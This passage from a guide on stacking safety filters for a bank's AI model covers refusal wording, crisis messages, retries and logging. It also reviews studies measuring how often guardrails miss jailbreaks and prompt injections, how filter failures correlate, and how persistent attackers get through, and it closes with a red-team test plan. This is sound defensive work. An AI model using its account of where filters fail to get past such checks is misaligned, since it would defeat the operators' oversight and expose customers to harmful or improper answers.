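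Setting expectations early may also help. GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes three screens that new users see. The first explains what the assistant is for and what it covers. A customer who knows that the bank's assistant can't recommend investments should be less surprised when it declines. Neither study tested this kind of introduction.

### One voice for three kinds of refusal

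A refusal at the bank can come from the vendor filter, the custom classifier or the model itself. Customers have no reason to care which one it was. Without some design work, though, they might get an error, a stock apology or a paragraph of the model's own explanation for much the same request. The application should turn each outcome into wording that the bank has approved:

| What happened | What the customer reads | What the model sees in later turns |
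|---|---|---|
| The advice check stopped an answer | General information, a statement that the assistant can't judge what suits her, and how to reach an adviser | Her question and the replacement |
| A jailbreak check fired | A short refusal and a list of what the assistant can do | A note that it declined a request |
| A filter detected a risk of self-harm | A prepared message with a crisis line and a person to contact | Her message and the reply |
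| The message contained a card number | A request to remove the number and send the message again | Nothing |
| A required filter was down | An apology for a technical fault and another way to get help | Nothing, until she sends it again |
| The model declined | The approved wording for that subject | Her question and the approved wording |

The last row is the hardest to implement because a refusal written by the model produces no filter signal. The bank could adapt the idea behind GDS's router by giving the model a `decline` tool, with a short list of reasons, and telling it to use the tool whenever it can't help. The application would then supply the message shown to the user. The model will sometimes still refuse in its own words, so staff should also search the logs for common refusal phrases.

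The bank can tell customers that its assistant doesn't make personal recommendations, since the FCA publishes that rule anyway, but it shouldn't show them scores, thresholds or the text of the classifier's instructions. GDS published much of GOV.UK Chat's code but withheld the prompts, because its jailbreak tests had shown that seeing them would give an attacker a significant advantage (GDS, *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat*, 2025). The withheld material also contains inflammatory examples of how the assistant should not behave.

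A jailbreak refusal should be less specific than an advice refusal, and it shouldn't accuse anyone, because the text may have come from a scam email or a document that the customer shared in good faith. It should tell the customer that the assistant can't process the text and that the bank's staff can look at it.

When the advice check stops an answer, the application has to replace it with something useful. It could use a prepared explanation of the fund's charges and risks, or ask the model for a general answer and check that too. For the customer with savings in cash, the replacement might end with "I can't tell you whether this fund is right for you, but one of our advisers can discuss it." GDS hopes eventually to pass users to a department's support staff within the same conversation. Until the bank can do the same, it should give a phone number and its opening hours.

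Refusing early also saves the user time. GOV.UK Chat takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer, and because it checks the complete answer before showing it, a user can wait that long for a refusal. GDS is considering streaming answers, but says this would mean redesigning some of its safeguards. The router shortens the wait for some requests for advice by identifying them before the model writes an answer.

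### When the customer may be in danger

A refusal can harm someone who mentions suicide. A customer in debt might write that she can't see a reason to go on and then ask about her overdraft. If the vendor filter blocks the message and the application replies that her request broke the content rules, it tells a person in distress that she did something wrong.

The bank should handle these messages before any ordinary refusal. On Foundry, the application can recognise a self-harm block from the error and show the crisis message. It can use annotations to do the same for messages graded below the blocking threshold. If the custom classifier runs first, it needs its own crisis category, because it might otherwise block the message for another reason before the vendor filter checks it.

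The threshold for showing the crisis message should be low. If missing someone in danger is 99 times as bad as showing the message unnecessarily, then by the earlier formula it should appear whenever the estimated risk is above 1%. Many people who see it will be in no danger, so it should usually appear alongside an answer to their question. A woman whose husband has killed himself may welcome a helpline number, but she may also need to know how to close his account.

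People should write this message in advance, with specialist advice, and it should work without the model so the application can show it even when the model or a filter is down. The bank should also decide which staff see these messages and how quickly, and the assistant shouldn't imply that someone is watching if nobody is.

There is little evidence on the best wording. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a paper on types of refusal, cites two relevant studies. Tang and colleagues found that people seeking mental health support can experience a refusal as part of a relationship. Wester and colleagues found that people considered brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than ones that gave information or directed them elsewhere. Neither result shows that a particular crisis message keeps people safe. GDS's examples of question routing in GOV.UK Chat don't include a crisis message that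 could serve as a model.

### Retries and the conversation history

Applications often resend a request automatically after a network error, but they shouldn't do this after a filter blocks a prompt. If the filter gives the same verdict, the bank has wasted a call and added another violation to its record with the vendor. If the verdict changes, the text may have passed only because the filter missed it the second time.

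Retrying a blocked answer carries a similar risk. The bank's output check catches 88% of improper recommendations, so each has a 12% chance of getting through. Suppose the model recommends the fund every time it answers a customer's question, and the application keeps generating answers until one passes. If the filter's errors are independent, the chance that the customer receives a recommendation within three tries is 1 − 0.88³, or about 32%. The application should retry at most once, with an instruction to give only general information, and use a prepared reply if that also fails. Anthropic's fallback differs because the vendor chooses which refusals another model may answer.

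Blocked text can also cause problems later in the conversation if it stays in the history. GDS's *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that the assistant, like most assistants, uses earlier messages to interpret new ones. A blocked message can trigger further refusals, as on Claude. After a blocked answer, the model may build on a recommendation that the user never saw.

The bank therefore needs to store the conversation on the customer's screen, the history it sends to the model, and its own log separately. When it removes a blocked message from the model's history, it should leave a neutral note in its place. Otherwise the customer might ask "Why not?" and the model would have no context for the question.

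Removing too much from the history is also risky. Suppose a message blocked as a jailbreak also mentioned that the customer is 62 and wants a steady income. If she later asks about the bond fund, the advice check needs those details to recognise a personal recommendation. The application could save them separately for the classifier without returning the blocked message to the model. Crisis messages should stay in the history so that the model doesn't reply cheerfully to a follow-up question.

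GOV.UK Chat lets users clear their conversations, and GDS recommends doing so when they change the subject. Clearing the conversation might also help a user who keeps getting refusals, but she shouldn't have to discover that herself.

### Appeals and logs

In the appeals section of its transparency record, DSIT says only that the assistant makes no decisions. GOV.UK Chat can't turn down a benefit claim, but it does decide whether to answer a question, and someone it wrongly refuses may want a person to review the refusal. According to Which?, users can send feedback from a menu beside the text box. The privacy notice explains how to complain about the use of personal data, which is a separate matter from a wrong refusal.

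The bank could put a link next to each refusal that reads "Was this a mistake?" Clicking it would send the case to staff with a reference number, so the customer wouldn't have to repeat a sensitive message over the phone. If staff agree that the refusal was a mistake, they should answer the original question as well as correct the filter. They can then add the case to the regression set and to the custom classifier's list of permitted answers.

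Appeals will reveal only a fraction of the errors. If the output check wrongly blocks 380 answers a day and one affected customer in 50 complains, the bank will hear about roughly eight. It will hear about even fewer of the improper answers the check misses, because a customer who receives an improper recommendation may be happy with it. Staff therefore also need to review a random sample of answers that passed. GDS monitors live conversations automatically and flags possible problems for people to review. It also has a private code repository, *govuk-chat-monitoring*, for finding unintended responses.

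For each refusal, the log should record which filter fired, the category and score, the versions of the filter and its settings, and the message the customer saw. Without these details, staff can't tell a bad threshold from a badly worded refusal.

Such logs will contain some of the most private things that customers write. GDS keeps questions, answers and details of the model's responses for 12 months and limits access to approved members of its AI team. It tells users that clearing a conversation doesn't immediately delete it from GDS's servers. The bank should be equally clear about this, and might keep the full text of crisis messages for less time than the verdicts. It could also keep some private data out of the log, as GOV.UK Chat's first check does by rejecting a message containing a card number before the application saves it.

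## Comparative tests: how much the filters catch and what stacking adds

GDS can't count the jailbreaks its checks missed, because nobody labels live messages in advance. Researchers avoid this problem by testing several filters on the same labelled prompts. These tests show how much filters differ, but provide less evidence about stacking, because most tests run each filter alone.

### Three cloud platforms on the same prompts

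Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the built-in filters of three unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products for protecting AI systems and advertises them in the article, so the team has an interest in finding gaps in the built-in filters. Testing finished before 10 March 2025, and the platforms may have changed considerably since then.

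Unit 42 tested each platform with 1,000 harmless prompts, including general-knowledge questions, maths problems and requests to review code. It also used 123 jailbreaks from a public collection, all of which had worked in earlier tests. It used the same main model on each platform and switched on every filter for harmful content and attacks at the strictest setting.

| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
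|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks the input filter blocked (of 123) | 65 | 112 | 114 |
| Harmless prompts the input filter blocked (of 1,000) | 1 | 6 | 131 |
| Harmful answers with only the input filter on | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answers with only the output filter on | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Without any filters, the model refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks and gave harmful answers to the other 14. With the input filters on, Platforms 2 and 3 reduced that number to zero. Fourteen prompts are too few to show that the filters catch nearly all such jailbreaks, because a filter that misses 19% of them would still have a 5% chance of blocking all 14.

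The output filters stopped 9, 13 and 8 of the 14 harmful answers. They blocked at most two answers to the 1,000 harmless prompts, because a model rarely writes anything harmful in reply to a harmless question. The bank can't expect its advice check to do as well, because proper and improper answers can be very similar.

Platform 3's input filter caught two more jailbreaks than Platform 2's and wrongly blocked 125 more harmless prompts. At those rates, the bank would stop about three more jailbreaks a day with Platform 3 and wrongly block about 12,400 more legitimate messages. Platform 3 might do better at a milder setting, but Unit 42 tested only the strictest. Of Platform 3's 131 wrongful blocks, 95 were maths questions, so a bank whose customers ask how much interest they will earn should test such questions before choosing a filter like this.

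Unit 42 tested the input and output filters separately, so its results don't show how many harmful answers would get past both, which is the most useful number for anyone who stacks them. On Platform 1, five harmful answers got past the input filter and five got past the output filter. Together, the two filters could have missed anywhere from none to five, depending on how many of the same answers got past both.

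Some of the article's figures are also inconsistent. Platform 1's blocked and missed jailbreaks add up to 116 instead of 123, and another table lists only 2, 1 and 0 blocks by the output filters. The smaller counts may come from runs in which the input filters had already removed most of the jailbreaks, but Unit 42 doesn't make this clear.

### Security, delay and usefulness

Wang and colleagues tested nine published guardrails, in 13 configurations, against nine kinds of attack. They measured security by how often an attack got past the guardrail and how often it got past both the guardrail and the main model. They measured efficiency by the added delay and the extra memory used on a graphics processor. They measured usefulness by counting wrongful blocks on 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful.

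The main models attacked were Llama 3, an open model from Meta, and Vicuna, an older open model with weaker safety training. GuardReasoner, a model that reasons in writing before giving its verdict, was the most secure guardrail. As an input check, it cut the average attack success rate from 23.7% to 13.5% on Llama 3 and from 64.9% to 15.6% on Vicuna. But it was also among the slowest guardrails and used the most memory. Most of the others added less than half a second of delay.

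The rate of wrongful blocks varied more than the delay. One version of SelfDefend, which asks a second language model to look for harmful parts of a prompt, blocked 22.1% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. WildGuard, another model-based filter, blocked more than 10% of them when it checked inputs, but fewer than 5% when it checked outputs by reading the question and answer together. The bank's plan to check answers for advice, with the question as context, fits this result.

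Wang and colleagues also combined their five measures into one score, giving each equal weight. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, came first even though it let about 60% of attacks through, because it was fast and needed almost no memory. GuardReasoner's input check came last. But a bank that rents its filters has little reason to care how much memory they use. If we average only the other four measures, WildGuard's output check comes first. A team should therefore decide which measures matter to it before using such a ranking.

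The paper's abstract promises insights into combining defences, but its experiments don't test any two guardrails together.

### What a filter adds to a model that already refuses

Every test with a safety-trained model involves two stacked layers, because an attack has to get past both the filter and the model's own refusals. The results from Wang and colleagues therefore show whether those two layers fail on the same prompts.

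Each model received 1,000 jailbreaks collected from the internet. Without a filter, 78 succeeded against Llama 3 and 474 against Vicuna. If a filter's misses were independent of a model's, the filter would let through the same share of the jailbreaks that succeeded against that model as of all 1,000. The table compares this prediction with the results for three input filters.

| Filter | Llama 3: predicted successes | Llama 3: actual | Vicuna: predicted successes | Vicuna: actual |
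|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | 21 | 20 | 124 | 50 |
| Llama Guard | 44 | 62 | 267 | 194 |
| GradSafe | 47 | 77 | 471 | 471 |

GradSafe blocked 40% of the jailbreaks aimed at Llama 3, but successful attacks fell only from 78 to 77, so Llama 3 would have refused nearly everything it blocked anyway. GradSafe examines the main model's gradients, which measure how the model's internal settings would have to change to make a given answer more likely. A filter that relies on the main model for evidence may well fail on the same prompts as that model. SelfDefend uses a separate language model, and its misses were almost unrelated to Llama 3's.

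On Vicuna, SelfDefend and Llama Guard did better than expected under independence. Perhaps the prompts they let through were milder, so the researchers' judge was less likely to score Vicuna's answers as fully harmful. The same filter on the same prompts added less protection than expected with one model and more with another. The bank should therefore test a filter together with its own main model, and repeat the test if it changes models.

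GuardReasoner shows a milder version of the same effect. On Llama 3, its output check missed about half as many attacks as its input check (14.1% against 28.0%), yet the whole system was slightly less secure with the output check than with the input check. Wang and colleagues suggest that the output check's catches overlapped with the model's own refusals.

### Measurements of whole stacks

Few researchers have compared stacked filters with single ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed wrote in August 2026 that nobody had measured whether any two safeguards for language models fail on different inputs, though Anthropic's comparison of its own probe and classifiers is an exception. In October, Yang found only one earlier measurement of correlated failures in a stack.

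Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each of the seven safeguards in their stack separately, adapting the attack to each one. Without any safeguard, 74% of the attacks on their main test model, Vicuna, succeeded. A guard classifier alone reduced this to 3%, another safeguard alone reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. The guard classifier therefore provided most of the stack's protection, but it let 19% of attacks through when the researchers used a different kind.

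They also attacked the full stack. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, more attacks succeeded than the separate tests had predicted.

Two filters may miss the same things because of the attacks rather than the filters. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran one attack twice on the unprotected model and compared which harmful requests succeeded each time. The two runs had a correlation of 0.62 because the model answers some requests more readily than others. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that level. The cause of shared misses matters to someone designing a better filter, but for the bank, an attack that both filters miss gets through whatever the cause.

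Yang expresses the overlap as a number of effective layers. If two filters have miss rates *m₁* and *m₂* and both miss a share *J* of the violations, then

effective layers = ln *J* / ln √(*m₁m₂*)

The result is 2 when the filters' misses are independent, and close to 1 when two equally accurate filters miss the same jailbreaks. The bank's filters miss 20% and 30% of jailbreaks. If 12 of the 200 jailbreaks each day get past both filters, the filters count as 2 layers, but if 30 get past both, they count as 1.35.

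A filter's accuracy by itself is a poor guide to what it adds to other filters. In Yang's tests on AI agents' actions, any two of the language-model judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the text-matching rules plus one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. Yang also tested adding either the rules or a fourth judge to a group of three judges. The rules and the fourth judge each missed about 13% to 14% of harmful actions when used alone. But over the four possible groups of three, the rules caught 86 actions that the judges had missed, while a fourth judge caught 22. A crude blocklist that missed 86% of harmful actions when used alone caught nine of the actions that the judges had missed.

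The size of the rules' advantage depended on how Yang counted actions that a filter referred to a person for review. The figures above count referrals as misses. If referrals count as catches, the gap is much smaller, with the rules adding 31 and the fourth judge adding 21.

### The same detector on different traffic

A filter's results may not carry over to another application. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several detectors on 694 prompts and then tested them on similar prompts and on three other collections. The first contained harmful requests among ordinary instructions, the second mixed injections with harmless prompts that use suspicious words, and the third was a standard test of injection detection with 3,986 prompts.

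They also tested LLM Guard, a security toolkit with a ready-made injection detector, without retraining it. The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught when allowed to block 5% of the harmless prompts wrongly:

| Detector | Prompts like its training data | Harmful requests | Injections and suspicious-looking harmless prompts | Standard injection test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a small fine-tuned language model | 94% | 52% | 60% | 29% |
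| Classifier based on word frequencies | 62% | 28% | 54% | 15% |
| LLM Guard, not retrained | 27% | 21% | 0.3% | 33% |

DeBERTa's score fell from 94% on familiar prompts to 29% on the standard injection test. With wrongful blocks capped at 1%, it fell from 74% to 10%. Its average of 60% on the suspicious-looking prompts is unreliable, because the results varied widely when the researchers trained it on different samples of the same data.

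LLM Guard did best of the three on the standard test, but caught only one of 339 injections when the harmless prompts looked suspicious. A bank customer might easily write such a prompt, for instance "Please ignore my previous message, I've found the statement." If the bank chose LLM Guard for its score on the standard test and then raised the threshold until customers stopped complaining about blocked messages, it might have almost no protection.

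The best detector also depended on the measure. On the prompts with suspicious words, the word-frequency classifier had a higher overall F1 than DeBERTa (0.81 versus 0.73). But when wrongful blocks were limited to 1%, DeBERTa caught 35% of the injections, compared with 23% for the word-frequency classifier.

A detector trained on far more than 694 prompts might transfer better, and the harmful requests weren't a fair test of LLM Guard's detector, which looks for injections. But the catch rates are also too generous, because Akinrele and Gowda calculated them using thresholds based on the test set's own scores, while the bank has to set its threshold beforehand.

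A vendor's published accuracy therefore applies to one set of prompts and one threshold. The bank should at least ask which harmless prompts the vendor used.

Adaptive attackers have also repeatedly defeated filters that did well on fixed test sets, as Alotaibi and Ahmed note.

### Can a filter be a security boundary?

A security boundary is a point that an attacker can't get past, whatever they send. Critics hold that a filter can't be one, and that developers have to limit harm by restricting what the system can do. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre took this position in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

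The title refers to an old kind of attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and a badly written site runs it. Programmers can prevent this by passing the command and the typed text to the database separately. A language model lacks this separation because it reads the bank's instructions and the customer's document as one stream of text. Akinrele and Gowda, citing the Centre's post, write that keeping instructions apart from data is much harder in these systems than in ordinary software.

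The critics' case is strongest when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose the bank's two filters together miss 6% of jailbreaks. If each attempt is independent, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting one through in 12 attempts. If the filters missed only 1%, the attacker would need 69 attempts, which a program can send in minutes. An assistant with no payment tool can't make a payment however many attempts the attacker makes. Critics can add that filters may do harm if a 99% test score reassures a team enough to connect the assistant to payments.

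The case for filters doesn't depend on their stopping everyone. Most people who try a jailbreak are not skilled or persistent, and many copy one that somebody else has published. Unit 42 tested prompts of that kind, and two of the three input filters reduced the harmful answers to zero. Filters also make attacks take longer. Anthropic's red teamers spent thousands of hours attacking its first classifiers, and few attackers have that much time.

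The bank can also respond to blocked attempts. If it suspended a customer's access to the assistant after three blocked jailbreaks, an attacker would no longer have unlimited attempts, and would have about a 17% chance of getting one past the filters before losing access. To keep trying, the attacker would have to open another bank account and pass another identity check. Suspending customers doesn't help against an injection hidden in a document, though, because the customer who uploads it may be innocent.

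The defenders' best argument concerns product rules. Limits on tools can't stop an assistant from recommending a fund, so something has to check its answers. Violations usually happen because the model is too helpful to an ordinary customer rather than because of an attack.

The critics are right about assistants that can take actions, though the defenders are right about those that only produce text. The bank can ask what would happen if both filters missed everything for a day. If the assistant can only explain products and show customers their own balances, some people would get improper advice, but the bank could identify them from its logs and contact them. If it can also send money, the bank might never recover the losses. The bank should therefore restrict payments or require a person to approve them, however well the filters do in tests. Since one safeguard provided most of the protection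 in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, the critics can also reasonably argue that money for another filter would be better spent on tighter permissions.

### A test plan for the bank's own stack

The bank needs to know how its two filters do on its own traffic and with its own model. It can find out in stages:

1. Collect 200 known attacks, 200 answers that break the advice rule, 200 harmless texts that look like violations, and 10,000 real customer messages with the assistant's answers. None of these should come from the data used to train the classifier or set its threshold.
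2. Decide how to count partial outcomes, such as sending a message to the restricted assistant. Yang found that counting referrals to a person as catches instead of misses reversed five conclusions.
3. Send the attacks to the main model with the filters off or only reporting, and note which ones it refuses.
4. Run each filter alone on every text it is meant to judge, and save the individual verdicts along with the version of the filter or model that produced them. In Yang's tests, a provider supplied a different version of one judge from the one requested in 50 of 112 batches.
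5. Run the complete application and record what appears on the customer's screen.

The saved verdicts allow the bank to count shared misses. Suppose the 200 attacks give these invented results:

| | Custom classifier catches | Custom classifier misses |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor filter catches | 124 | 36 |
| Vendor filter misses | 16 | 24 |

If the two filters' misses were independent, both would again miss 12 of the same attacks. They both missed 24, so the pair protects about as well as 1.5 independent layers. With only 200 attacks in the test, the true share that both miss could be from about 8% to 17%, which is too uncertain for the bank to choose between two similar filters.

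The bank should then check how many of the 24 attacks the model itself refuses. If it refuses 15, nine succeed, and staff should read all nine. If most of those involve uploaded documents, a better document check will help more than a third general-purpose filter. For the advice rule, the bank should make the same table using its own question and answer checks.

If the complete application lets through more than the nine attacks, or blocks more harmless texts than expected from the separate verdicts, the parts are affecting one another. One filter may be changing the text the next one receives, or the application may not be acting on a verdict.

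The bank uses the 10,000 real messages and their answers to measure how often the filters would block legitimate ones. It runs both filters on them in shadow mode, and staff read everything that either filter would have blocked. If 300 of 400 such cases turn out to be legitimate, the rate of wrongful blocks is about 3%, give or take a third of a percentage point. Staff should also calculate the rate separately for questions about investments. The 200 harmless lookalikes help to explain such errors, but the bank should leave them out of the rate because it chose them to be difficult.

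Finally, the bank should ask a few people who know how the stack works to try to get past it, using a copy with no real customer data or working payment tools. These testers should be able to see which of their attempts the filters block, as a persistent attacker would, and should record their hours as well as their successes. The bank should add any attack that works to the regression set and repeat the exercise after a major change to either filter, the main model or the assistant's tools.
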